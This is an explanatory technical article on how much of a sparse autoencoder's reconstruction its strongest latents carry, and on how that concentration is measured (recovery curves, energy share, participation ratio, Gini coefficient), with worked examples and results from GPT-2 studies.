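# How much of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction its few most active latents carry, and how that concentration is measured

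## What does it mean for a few latents to carry a reconstruction?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to approximate the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every layer, computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, the list has 768 numbers. The autoencoder might describe them with a few dozen directions, some with large weights and others with tiny ones. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. Because the terms of the sum differ in size, researchers can ask how much of the vector the largest few supply, which is a different question from how good the whole sum is.

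### Why concepts may share dimensions

In many layers of a language model, each entry of an activation vector is the output of one neuron. Few neurons seem to respond to only one thing, which makes the vector hard to interpret entry by entry. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

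*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an influential explanation of how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. In this account, a network represents a feature (some property of the input, such as being in French) as a direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles need only be close to right angles, it has room for vastly more, a number exponential in the dimension. The overlap between directions causes interference, meaning that a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every feature whose direction overlaps with it. When features are rare, overlapping ones seldom occur together, and the network can filter out the small amount of interference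 that remains.

Elhage and colleagues named this arrangement superposition and produced it in very small networks. They gave one network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

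The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller case. Two features, each either 0 or 1 and each present with probability $p$, share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A nonlinear readout can treat a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second. It makes mistakes only when both features are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability $p^2$, so it works well when the features are rare. For $p = 0.05$ it recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

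All of this concerns networks whose features the experimenter chose, but nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model. Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove that the model's feature directions overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not interfere. Some concepts may not be single directions. Days and months, for example, appear to lie on circles in two-dimensional planes, though researchers still dispute how to interpret this. Looking for overlapping directions therefore relies on a hypothesis about the network, and the method will return directions whether or not that hypothesis is true.

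### The encoder and the decoder

Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which is too few if superposition is real. A sparse autoencoder can return more because its hidden layer is wider than the vector it reads. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained one on a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's announcement of the work, they extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million hidden units on GPT-4.

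Each hidden unit is a latent. The encoder computes how strongly every latent fires on the activation vector $x$, and the decoder builds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from the result:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i .$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, which is zero or positive, and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, a fixed vector with the same dimension as $x$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the activations to zero. The bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the same for every input, and the decoder outputs only this bias when no latent is active. The output depends on $z_i$ and $d_i$ only through their product, so doubling $d_i$ and halving $z_i$ leaves it unchanged. Many autoencoders therefore fix the norm of every $d_i$ at one, which makes $z_i$ the norm of latent $i$'s contribution.

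Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small. If thousands of spare latents could all fire at once, this would be easy, but the result would be useless for interpretation. The sum is kept short because, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in the primer in *Position*, a whole dataset may span very many concepts while a single sentence or image contains only a handful.

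### Four ways to keep the sum short

Bricken and colleagues used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. To the squared error they added a penalty $\lambda \sum_i z_i$, the L1 norm of the activations. This penalty drives weak latents to zero, but it also shrinks the activations of latents that should be active, because making a correct activation slightly too small always lowers the penalty. Gao and colleagues checked for this shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then solving for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders, these were larger on average than the activations the encoder had produced.

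*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates the difficulty with one latent. Its pre-activation, the number that enters $\sigma$, is high when the feature is present and low when it is absent, but not always below zero. ReLU lets the small positive values through. Lowering the latent's bias removes them, but it also reduces every genuine activation by the amount the bias was lowered.

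TopK removes the penalty. For each input, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, and the main training loss is just the squared error. The number of active latents, $k$, is fixed before training, and no penalty shrinks their activations. In Gao and colleagues' refinement test, TopK activations showed no bias towards zero. The drawback is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, regardless of how much there is in it to describe.

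Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, select the active latents across a whole batch rather than separately for each input. With $k = 32$ and a batch of 4,096 inputs, BatchTopK keeps the 131,072 largest activations in the batch, so a complicated input can have more active latents than a simple one. In one of their autoencoders, some inputs had a single active latent and others had over 80. At test time, they use a fixed threshold instead, so that an input's code doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. They estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of several batches.

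The JumpReLU method of Rajamanoharan and colleagues learns a separate threshold for each latent. It sets pre-activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The training loss penalizes the number of active latents, not their size. This number is hard to train on because a slight shift in a threshold doesn't change it for nearly every input, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over the whole dataset, however, the loss changes smoothly with the threshold, at a rate that depends on the inputs whose pre-activations are right at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this rate from inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around it. Reaching a desired number of active latents normally requires trying several penalty weights, but they also describe a loss that targets a chosen number directly.

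These choices affect the weakest terms in the sum most. A ReLU encoder can keep weakly active latents that a threshold or a TopK rule would set to zero, so two codes with 32 active latents each may be rather different.

### L0, explained variance and dead latents

Papers usually plot autoencoders on two axes, one of which is L0, the average number of latents active per input. For a TopK autoencoder, L0 is $k$. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering more than 200 autoencoders, gives 20 to 200 as the typical range for L0 because earlier work found the most interpretable latents there.

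The other axis is the quality of the reconstruction, for which the common measure is explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation vector over the dataset. A perfect reconstruction has an explained variance of 1. An autoencoder that always returned the mean would have 0, and a worse one can go below. Some papers report the fraction on the right instead, as "fraction of variance unexplained" or "normalized" error, and one converts by subtracting from 1. The preparation of the data matters too. Gao and colleagues centre every activation vector and scale it to length one before the autoencoder reads it, so long vectors carry no extra weight in their figures, and one should not set those figures directly beside results on raw vectors.

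An autoencoder can explain much of the variance in its data while recovering few of the true directions. In their survey, Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and co-workers on synthetic data, where the true directions are known. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents for 3,200 true directions and explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the true directions had a close match among the learned ones. A direction can also have high variance but matter little to the network's output. The survey cites a case from Braun and co-workers in which an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, although disturbing that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output.

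Neither axis measures how many latents are in use. Some stop firing during training and have little chance to recover, because they no longer affect the output. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues use nearly the same cut-off, fewer than one token in 10 million. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their 16-million-latent autoencoder by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents on the live latents' reconstruction error. A dictionary can therefore have far fewer directions in use than its nominal size suggests.

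### Two autoencoders with the same scores

Suppose two autoencoders, A and B, each use 32 latents on every input and have an explained variance of 0.80. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the bias equals the mean vector, that every input lies at a squared distance of 100 from that mean, and that the directions active on an input are at right angles to each other, so their squared activations add up. Each autoencoder then accounts for 80 of the 100 units of squared distance.

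In A, three latents have an activation of 5 and contribute 25 each. The other 29 contribute 5 in total, with activations of about 0.4. In B, all 32 latents have the same activation, about 1.6, and contribute 2.5 each. Keeping only the three strongest latents lowers the explained variance from 0.80 to 0.75 in A and from 0.80 to 0.075 in B.

A and B both have an L0 of 32 and an explained variance of 0.80. The two sums may even give the same $\hat{x}$, in which case no test on the reconstruction can distinguish them, including the common one of putting $\hat{x}$ back into the language model and measuring how much worse it predicts text. Most training losses are also equal for A and B, because they use squared error, with or without a count of active latents. The L1 penalty differs, because the activations sum to about 27 in A and 51 in B. Only experiments can show whether that makes real ReLU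 autoencoders more like A. Directions in real autoencoders also overlap, so contributions do not add up as neatly as they do here, and both the ranking of latents and the formula for their share need care.

Whether a few latents carry most of a reconstruction matters because people usually look at only the strongest few for each token and read their labels. A passage of 100 tokens with 32 active latents each has 3,200 entries, and hardly anyone reads them all. The labels themselves also come largely from strong activations. Peng and colleagues explain that one interprets a latent by examining the tokens on which it takes large values, or by having a language model state what the high-valued texts have in common and the low-valued ones lack. Labels are therefore probably least reliable for weakly active latents. Gao and colleagues ask a closely related question, which is how much performance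 one gives up by using only the parts of a model one can interpret. They rebuilt GPT-2's activation vectors from simple text-pattern explanations of the latents and measured how much worse its predictions became.

For somebody who reads three labels per token, the share those three latents carry limits how much the labels can explain. Even if every label is right, the reader has covered at most 75% of the variation in the activation vector with A and at most 7.5% with B. The labels may also be wrong, and the network may depend on something in the remainder, even if it is small.

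A high share is not a merit in itself. Gao and colleagues, and later Karvonen and colleagues, note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a direction for each one. The top latent would carry the whole reconstruction, but its label would be only a name for that one vector.

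## Which latents count as the top ones, and how is their share computed?

The latents of A and B were easy to rank because their directions were at right angles, so the latents with the largest activations also reduced the error most. In practice, people use "top-k" for several different rankings, which can select different latents from the same code.

### By activation, by total importance or by concept

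Measuring how much the strongest latents contribute on one input starts with ranking the active latents by their activation on that input. Gao and colleagues do this with a trained autoencoder by replacing its activation function with one that keeps only the $m$ largest values, where $m$ can differ from the $k$ used in training. The function selects latents separately for each token, so a latent can rank first on one token and not be selected on the next.

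Sorting latents by $z_i$ makes sense only if all decoder directions have the same norm; otherwise they have to be sorted by $z_i\|d_i\|$. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this problem by rescaling every decoder direction to unit norm after each training step. We assume unit norms from here on unless a formula includes $\|d_i\|$.

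A ranking by total importance gives each latent a single score for the whole dataset. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses a latent's energy, $E_i = \mathbb{E}[z_i^2]$, which is its mean squared activation over all inputs, including those on which it is zero. The paper studies models that map images and captions into a shared space, so it computes the energy separately for each and averages the two. Chaudhry and colleagues instead use the firing rate, the fraction of inputs on which the latent is active.

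Suppose one latent fires on one token in 10,000 with an activation of 10, and another fires on every token with an activation of 0.5. The rare latent has an energy of 0.01 and the common one 0.25, so the common latent ranks higher by energy and far higher by firing rate. But when the rare latent fires, its squared activation is 400 times the common one's. A test that keeps the 100 latents with the highest energy uses the same 100 on every input, so it may drop the rare latent even when it fires.

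Ranking latents by their usefulness for a labelled concept doesn't depend on the size of their activations. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 datasets of yes-or-no questions about text. For each dataset, they fitted one logistic classifier per latent, with that latent as its only input, and recorded the lowest loss among them. The classifier multiplies its input by a fitted weight, so a weak latent that separates the two classes cleanly achieves a lower loss than a strong one that fires on both. The input is the latent's pre-activation, so the latent with the lowest loss may be one that TopK sets to zero on most of the examples. Concentration ratios for probe accuracy use this kind of ranking, extended to more than one latent.

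Dhimoïla and colleagues found that latents can be important over the dataset but of little use for a particular task. In autoencoders trained on six image-and-caption models, a handful of very high-energy latents fired only on images or only on captions. The researchers removed all such single-modality latents and measured how often the reconstructed vectors still matched an image to its own caption among 256 candidates. The share of correct matches fell by 0.125 for CLIP, an OpenAI model, and by at most 0.021 for the other five. Some of the highest-energy latents were therefore close to useless for matching, although removing them would badly damage the reconstruction. These autoencoders had an extra training term that encourages matching images and captions to have similar codes. The term probably helped to separate the single-modality latents from those used for matching, since without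 it the share for CLIP fell by 0.224.

### What removing one latent does to the error

One can also rank latents by how much worse the reconstruction gets when each is removed. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the residual, the part of the activation vector that the full reconstruction misses. Without latent $i$ the residual becomes $r + z_i d_i$, so the squared error changes by

$$\Delta_i = \|r + z_i d_i\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = 2 z_i\,(r\cdot d_i) + z_i^2\,\|d_i\|^2 .$$

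This is the leave-one-out contribution. If $z_i$ has the best possible value given the other latents, the residual is orthogonal to $d_i$, so the middle term is zero and $\Delta_i$ equals the squared activation. Ranking latents by activation then gives the same order as ranking them by contribution.

An encoder that computes every activation in a single pass doesn't guarantee this. If $z_i$ is too small, as the L1 penalty tends to make it, some of $d_i$ remains in the residual, so $r \cdot d_i$ is positive and the latent contributes more than $z_i^2$. If $z_i$ is too large, $r \cdot d_i$ is negative. For example, if a latent has an activation of 1 where 0.4 would have been best, then $r \cdot d_i = -0.6$ and $\Delta_i = -1.2 + 1 = -0.2$, so deleting the latent improves the reconstruction.

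There is a little evidence that autoencoders activate many such latents. In a forum comment, Bussmann, one of the authors of BatchTopK, described a pruning rule found by software agents running Anthropic's model Claude. It computes

$$s_i = r\cdot d_i + z_i\|d_i\|^2$$

for every active latent and sets the latent to zero unless $s_i$ exceeds a threshold. He reported that this removed roughly a third of the active latents. The score is related to $\Delta_i$ but isn't the same. Deleting a latent increases the error only if $s_i$ is larger than $z_i\|d_i\|^2/2$, so a threshold of zero is more lenient than the exact rule. It removes only latents whose best activation, with the others held fixed, would be zero or negative. The latent in the example above has a score of 0.4 and would survive.

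We can infer very little about language models from the figure of one third, because it comes from artificial data with known features, and Bussmann had not tried the rule on the benchmark that Karvonen and co-workers built for real models. He reported an F1 score of 0.989, which measures how accurately latents detect the true features, not how well they reconstruct the vector. Agents that test many ideas against one score will also keep some that did well by luck.

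One weakness of the rule is that it scores every latent against the same residual and then deletes all the rejected ones together. Suppose two latents have the same direction $d$ and an activation of 1 each, while the input contains only one unit of $d$. The reconstruction overshoots by $d$, the squared error is 1, and both latents score zero. Deleting either one would make the reconstruction perfect, but deleting both brings the error back to 1. A careful leave-one-out ranking therefore has to recompute the residual after every deletion.

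Dhimoïla and colleagues report two step-by-step measures, C-insertion and C-deletion. For each input, they sort the active latents by their contribution to a chosen quantity, then add or remove them one at a time. When that quantity is reconstruction error, they consider the results not very informative because the measures mostly track how quickly the sorted activations fall. This happens because the directions are nearly orthogonal, which makes activation a very good proxy for contribution. The rate of fall indicates how concentrated the reconstruction is, so the measures are more useful here than for their original purpose, provided that the directions are nearly orthogonal.

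### The share of the top latents

Most measures of concentration start from the ranking by activation. Let $S_m(x)$ be the $m$ active latents with the largest activations on input $x$. The partial reconstruction keeps these and sets the rest to zero, without adjusting the activations that remain:

$$\hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i\in S_m(x)} z_i\,d_i .$$

Putting $\hat{x}_m$ in place of $\hat{x}$ in the formula for explained variance gives $\text{EV}(m)$, and plotting $\text{EV}(m)$ against $m$ gives the recovery curve. It starts at $m=0$, where the decoder outputs only its bias, and reaches the full explained variance once every active latent is included. The concentration ratio for explained variance compares a point on the curve with its end:

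$$C(m) = \frac{\text{EV}(m)}{\text{EV}(\text{all})} .$$

One can also fix the ratio and report the number of latents needed to reach it, such as $m_{90}$, the smallest $m$ for which $C(m)$ is at least 0.9.

Other measures need only the code. The energy share adds up the squared activations of the top $m$ latents and divides by the sum over all active latents. The L1 share does the same with the activations themselves:

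$$\text{energy share} = \frac{\sum_{i\in S_m} z_i^2}{\sum_i z_i^2}, \qquad \text{L1 share} = \frac{\sum_{i\in S_m} z_i}{\sum_i z_i} .$$

A small case shows how these differ. Suppose the bias equals the mean vector and an input differs from the mean by

$$4d_1 + 2d_2 + d_3 + d_4 + u,$$

where the four directions are orthonormal (at right angles to one another and of length one) and $u$ is a unit vector at right angles to all of them that the autoencoder misses. The squared distance from the mean is $16+4+1+1+1 = 23$. Treating this input as the whole dataset, the full code explains 22/23 of the variance, or 0.957. The top latent alone explains 16/23, or 0.696, which makes its concentration ratio 16/22, or 0.727. Its energy share is also 16/22. Its L1 share is only 4/8, or one half.

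Adding the latents in order raises the explained variance from 0.696 to 0.870, 0.913 and finally 0.957. Two latents reach 90% of the full performance, because 20/22 is 0.909, so $m_{90}$ is 2. Explaining 90% of the variance itself takes three. A claim about how many latents are needed for "90% of the reconstruction" can refer to either measure.

The energy share equals the concentration ratio here because the active directions are orthonormal, the residual is orthogonal to them and the bias is the mean. When these conditions fail, the energy share no longer measures how much of the vector has been recovered. The L1 share doesn't measure that even in the ideal case, because orthogonal contributions add in squared length. It also gives the many weak latents far more weight than the energy share does. In autoencoder A of the previous section, the top three latents have an energy share of 0.94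 and an L1 share of 0.55.

Explained variance over a dataset also depends on how the inputs are combined. The formula for $\text{EV}(m)$ pools the errors of all inputs before dividing, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues compute an explained variance for each input and average the results. If one input is at a squared distance of 100 from the mean with an error of 20, and another is at a squared distance of 4 with an error of 4, pooling gives $1 - 24/104$, or 0.77, while averaging 0.8 and 0 gives 0.40. The results differ because pooling weights each input by its squared distance from the mean instead of equally. Averaging the concentration ratio itself over inputs is riskier, because its denominator can be close to zero on inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

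### Measures that do not need a choice of $m$

A ratio at $m=1$ and a ratio at $m=10$ may rank two autoencoders differently. Several measures use the whole distribution instead. Write $p_i = z_i^2/\sum_j z_j^2$ for each latent's fraction of the energy. The participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} = \frac{\left(\sum_i z_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i z_i^4},$$

and the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. Both $\text{PR}$ and $e^H$ can be read as an effective number of latents. If $n$ latents share the energy equally, both equal $n$, and if one latent has all of it, both equal 1. For autoencoders A and B the participation ratio is 3.4 and 32, although each has 32 active latents.

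The Gini coefficient, borrowed from the study of income inequality, sorts $n$ values from smallest to largest, $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(n)}$, and computes

$$G = \frac{2\sum_i i\,v_{(i)}}{n\sum_i v_{(i)}} - \frac{n+1}{n} .$$

It is 0 when all the values are equal and $1 - 1/n$ when one value makes up the whole total.

All of these can be applied to the activations as well as to their squares, and the results differ considerably. For the worked case they are:

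| Measure | Squared activations (16, 4, 1, 1) | Activations (4, 2, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top latent | 16/22 ≈ 0.73 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Participation ratio | 484/274 ≈ 1.77 | 64/22 ≈ 2.91 |
| Exponential of the entropy | 2.28 | 3.36 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.55 | 0.31 |

The same code can therefore have fewer than two effective latents or more than three. Squared activations are the better choice for the reconstruction because the decoder is trained to reduce squared error.

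The version in the right-hand column has other names in the literature. Chaudhry and colleagues call it the effective sample size and apply it to each latent's running average activation. Gao and colleagues apply it to the changes in GPT-2's output scores after they delete one latent, which gives an effective number of vocabulary tokens affected. They divide this by the number of scores and find 10 to 14% for latents and about 60% for single entries of the activation vector. For comparison, they give the value for a vector of random numbers, which is about $2/\pi$, or 64%, because random numbers are unequal in size. A code can likewise score well below 100% without any structure behind it.

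With the Gini coefficient it is necessary to say whether inactive latents count. Adding four silent latents to the worked case raises the coefficient for squared activations from 0.55 to 0.77, while the participation ratio and the entropy stay the same. If a fraction $f$ of the latents is silent, then

$$G = 1 - (1-f)(1-G_{\text{active}}),$$

so $G$ is at least $f$. An autoencoder that activates 32 of its 32,768 latents has a Gini coefficient above 0.999 on every input if one counts them all, whatever the active ones do. Within one input, the coefficient is informative only over the active latents.

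Counting silent latents is reasonable over a whole dataset, because dead latents are part of what one wants to detect. Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the dictionary's size, as Chaudhry and colleagues do, has a similar effect. Chaudhry and colleagues describe their results as the concentration of "activation mass", but their formulas for entropy, Gini coefficient and the share of the top latents use firing rates. A latent that fires weakly on half of all tokens therefore counts as much as one that fires strongly on half. The figures measure how unequally the latents are used and can't be converted into shares of a reconstruction.

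### Overlapping directions

When decoder directions overlap, as they do in trained autoencoders, removing a whole set of latents changes the error by the sum of their leave-one-out contributions plus a cross term for every pair:

$$\sum_i \Delta_i + 2\sum_{i<j} z_i z_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j) .$$

Two latents are enough to show how large the effect can be. Let both have an activation of 1, let the bias equal the mean, and let them rebuild the input exactly, so that $x - \bar{x} = d_1 + d_2$. If $c$ is the cosine between their directions, the input is at a squared distance of $2+2c$ from the mean. Keeping one latent leaves an error of exactly 1, so

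$$\text{EV}(1) = 1 - \frac{1}{2+2c} .$$

When the two latents are at right angles, one explains 50% of the variance. At a cosine of 0.8 it explains 72%, because it already covers most of what the other would add. At a cosine of −0.8 the two largely cancel and their sum has a squared length of only 0.4, so one latent overshoots and explains −150%, which is worse than returning the mean. The energy share and the L1 share are one half in all three cases, the participation ratio is 2 and each leave-one-out contribution is 1, so these measures can't distinguish the cases.

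The recovery curve can therefore fall before it rises. It can also pass 90% of the full performance and then drop back below that level, in which case $m_{90}$ is misleading and the whole curve is needed.

Overlap between two decoder directions affects these ratios only when both latents fire on the same input. Chaudhry and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with $k=32$ on Pythia 70M, a small open language model. The largest cosine between two of its decoder directions was 0.99, but the 90th percentile of their similarity measure was 0.33. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the largest cosine rounded to 1.00. Dhimoïla and colleagues found a largest cosine of about 0.5 in a TopK autoencoder on CLIP. The most similar pairs in these autoencoders apparently range from moderate overlap to exact duplicates, but each maximum describes a single pair, which may never fire together.

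Dhimoïla and colleagues also compute a measure of negative interference, which is large when latents with opposing directions are active together. It ranged from 0.0003 to 0.002 across six autoencoders on CLIP. This suggests that cancellation is rare in those autoencoders, but the measure can't be converted directly into lost variance. Computing the concentration ratio and the energy share on the same inputs would show directly how much they differ.

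Overlap also complicates the ranking. Matching pursuit, the encoder that Dhimoïla and colleagues use, repeatedly finds the direction that best matches the current residual, sets that latent's activation to the size of the match and subtracts its contribution. Every step reduces the error, but a latent chosen late can have a larger activation than one chosen early. For example, if the directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and the vector is $(5, 9)$, the matches are 5 and 4.2, so the encoder picks $(1, 0)$ first and leaves a residual of $(0, 9)$. The other direction now has a match of 7.2, which becomes its latent's activation. Keeping only the latent picked first reduces the squared error from 106 to 81, whereas keeping only the one with the larger activation reduces it to 97. For such an encoder, the order of selection is a better basis for a recovery curve than the size of the activations.

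### Denominator, floor and zero point

Even with orthogonal directions, a concentration ratio rises if the full reconstruction gets worse while the top latents explain the same share of the variance. Suppose the top latents explain 0.60 of the variance in each of two autoencoders. If the full code explains 0.90 in the first and 0.70 in the second, the ratios are 0.67 and 0.86, and the second is higher only because its weaker latents add less. A training method can therefore increase its ratio by making the weaker latents worse. Reporting $\text{EV}(m)$ and $\text{EV}(\text{all})$ with the ratio is enough to reveal this.

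The ratio also has a floor that depends on how many latents are active. The largest $m$ of $k$ numbers can't have a smaller average than all $k$, so the energy share of the top $m$ is at least $m/k$, with equality when the energy is uniform. In the orthogonal case this is a floor for the concentration ratio too. The top 5 latents of a code with $k=10$ carry at least half of the energy, and those of a code with $k=50$ at least a tenth. A ratio of 0.6 is thus close to the minimum for $k=10$ and far above it for $k=50$. Rescaling to

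$$\frac{C(m) - m/k}{1 - m/k}$$

gives 0.20 and 0.56. With overlapping directions the ratio can drop below $m/k$, as the cosine of −0.8 showed, and then the rescaled value is negative.

If the number of active latents varies, as with BatchTopK and JumpReLU, each input has its own floor. Suppose half of the inputs have 8 active latents and half have 56, for an average of 32. With $m=8$, the energy share is 1 on the inputs with 8 active latents and at least 1/7 on those with 56. The average share is then at least 0.57, more than twice the floor of 0.25 that an L0 of 32 would suggest. Such an autoencoder would look more concentrated than a TopK autoencoder with the same L0, even if energy were spread evenly over the active latents on every input.

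The decoder bias sets the zero point. Explained variance is measured from the mean vector, but with no latents active the decoder outputs $b_{\text{dec}}$, and

$$\text{EV}(0) = -\frac{\|\bar{x} - b_{\text{dec}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2} .$$

This is zero only if the bias equals the mean, and negative otherwise. The latents then have to make up the difference before they explain any variance. Suppose the total variance is 100, the squared distance from the bias to the mean is 50, and one latent supplies exactly the missing offset on every input. With that latent alone, the explained variance goes from −0.5 to 0. If the full code reaches 0.8, the latent has produced 0.5 of a total rise of 1.3, or 38%, but its concentration ratio is 0. Measuring both numerator and denominator from the actual starting point gives the 38%:

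$$C_0(m) = \frac{\text{EV}(m) - \text{EV}(0)}{\text{EV}(\text{all}) - \text{EV}(0)} .$$

$C_0$ measures how much of the decoder's output comes from the latents. $C$ is closer to what someone reading the labels wants to know, because a constant offset doesn't distinguish one input from another.

This problem arises in the matching-pursuit autoencoders of Dhimoïla and colleagues. These have no decoder bias, so the sum starts from the origin and latents must supply the average image vector and the average caption vector. The researchers found that the few high-energy latents specific to images or captions act as biases.

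One version of explained variance doesn't count the contribution of a latent that fires equally on every input. Chaudhry and colleagues divide the variance of the residual, rather than its mean square, by the variance of the activation vectors. Subtracting the same vector from every residual doesn't change its variance, so a constant error doesn't affect the result. If a latent fires with an activation of 3 on every input, deleting it can add 9 to the mean squared error without changing this version of explained variance. Two papers can therefore report different ratios for the same autoencoder and the same top latents.

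## How fast does reconstruction improve as latents are added in order of strength?

Gao and colleagues introduced the recovery test for sparse autoencoders in 2024 and called it "progressive recovery". In a progressive code, a receiver can rebuild a fair version of the signal from only part of the transmission. For an autoencoder, this means adding latents from strongest to weakest should steadily improve the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues took trained TopK autoencoders, varied the number $m$ of latents kept, and plotted the error for each $m$.

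The error fell until $m$ reached $k$, fell a little further just above $k$, then rose substantially. Makhzani and Frey, who proposed k-sparse autoencoders in 2013, had already reported the small improvement just above $k$. Gao and colleagues interpret the rise as a sort of overfitting to $k$. In ReLU autoencoders, the error kept falling until the sum contained every latent with a positive activation.

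### Why the error rises past $k$

A latent that ranks just below the cut on one input probably ranks above it on similar inputs, so training has given its activation a useful size. There is also usually another latent left to add. In OpenAI's autoencoders, the pre-activation ranked $k+1$ is almost always well above zero.

Much further down the ranking, a latent's pre-activation may be positive only because its direction overlaps with one already in the sum. Suppose an input differs from the decoder bias by $5d_1$, and the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, as it is at the start of Gao and colleagues' training. Suppose also that 100 other directions each have a cosine of 0.1 with $d_1$, and that their components perpendicular to $d_1$ are orthogonal to one another. The first latent alone reconstructs the input exactly, but each of the others still has a pre-activation of 0.5. Adding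 ten of them gives a squared error of about 2.7, and adding all 100 gives about 50, twice the error of using no latents.

During training, TopK sets these values to zero, so the loss never pushes them down. Real encoders move away from the transpose as they train, so the example shows how the damage can arise but not how large it is. Multi-TopK, a change to the training loss, removes the rise.

Gao and colleagues also tried replacing TopK at test time with a single threshold for all tokens, which lets the number of active latents vary. The two rules gave the same curve below $k$, but the threshold did worse above it. Selecting latents by rank or by size therefore makes little difference to the part of the curve that matters to someone reading only the top few labels. They plotted the error for this part but did not calculate what share of the full performance the first one or ten latents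 supply.

### One, ten and twenty latents in GPT-2

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports such shares for GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. The prompts have the form "When Mary and Tom went to the [place], Tom gave a [object] to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Munigety combined 16 names, 7 places and 7 objects, and varied which person the prompt mentions first. The autoencoder reads the activation vector at layer 9 on the last word of the prompt. It has 1,024 latents, and Munigety trained it on 2,000 prompts with an L1 penalty. It activates 87.3 latents on average and explains 99.7% of the variance.

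On 500 new prompts, Munigety kept the $m$ largest activations for each prompt and decoded them. One latent explained 25% of the variance, ten explained 84% and twenty explained 95%. Explained variance leveled off at about fifty latents. Because the full code explains nearly all the variance, the concentration ratios for explained variance are almost the same as these figures, and $m_{90}$ is between 10 and 20.

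The gains shrink quickly. The strongest latent adds 25 percentage points, the next nine add about 6.6 each, and the ten after that add about 1.1 each. The remaining 67 or so share less than 5 points. This code is far more concentrated than one in which all 87 latents carry equal energy at right angles to one another, where ten latents would supply 11%. The ceiling near fifty is well below the L0 of 87.3, although Munigety writes that it "matches". The difference suggests that dozens of the latents active on a typical prompt contribute almost nothing, as one would expect from a ReLU encoder that lets small positive values through.

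Munigety also measured the latents that a person would pick out as relevant to the task. For every name, at least one latent had a mean activation of 30 or more when that name was the correct answer and of 7 or less when it was the other name in the prompt. The most selective of these latents explained 3.4% of the variance, the top five 11.1%, the top ten 21.2% and the top fifteen 30.7%. Munigety concludes that the interpreted latents cover less than a third of what the vector encodes.

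That conclusion is sound, but the 31% isn't comparable to the main curve's value for fifteen latents, which lies between 84% and 95%. The main curve uses the strongest latents on each prompt, whereas the fifteen name latents are the same on every prompt. Only one name is correct on each prompt, so if the fifteen belong to different names, as the ten most selective do, about one of them fires strongly each time. In that case, 31% is roughly what one latent per prompt contributes, slightly more than the 25% from the latent with the largest activation.

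The strongest latent may do no better partly because of the formula for explained variance. Munigety uses the same one as Chaudhry and colleagues, which ignores constant errors, so a latent that fires equally strongly on every prompt could rank first each time and add nothing to the score.

One independent researcher did this study with one small autoencoder, and the data are unusually simple. Every vector comes from the same word, "to", so differences between current words add no variance. The prompts differ only in the two names, their order, the place and the object. If each of these choices shifted the vector by a fixed amount, all the vectors would lie in a space of at most 43 dimensions, and five latents per prompt could rebuild them. The measured reconstruction improves more slowly than that, but probably still much faster than it would on ordinary text.

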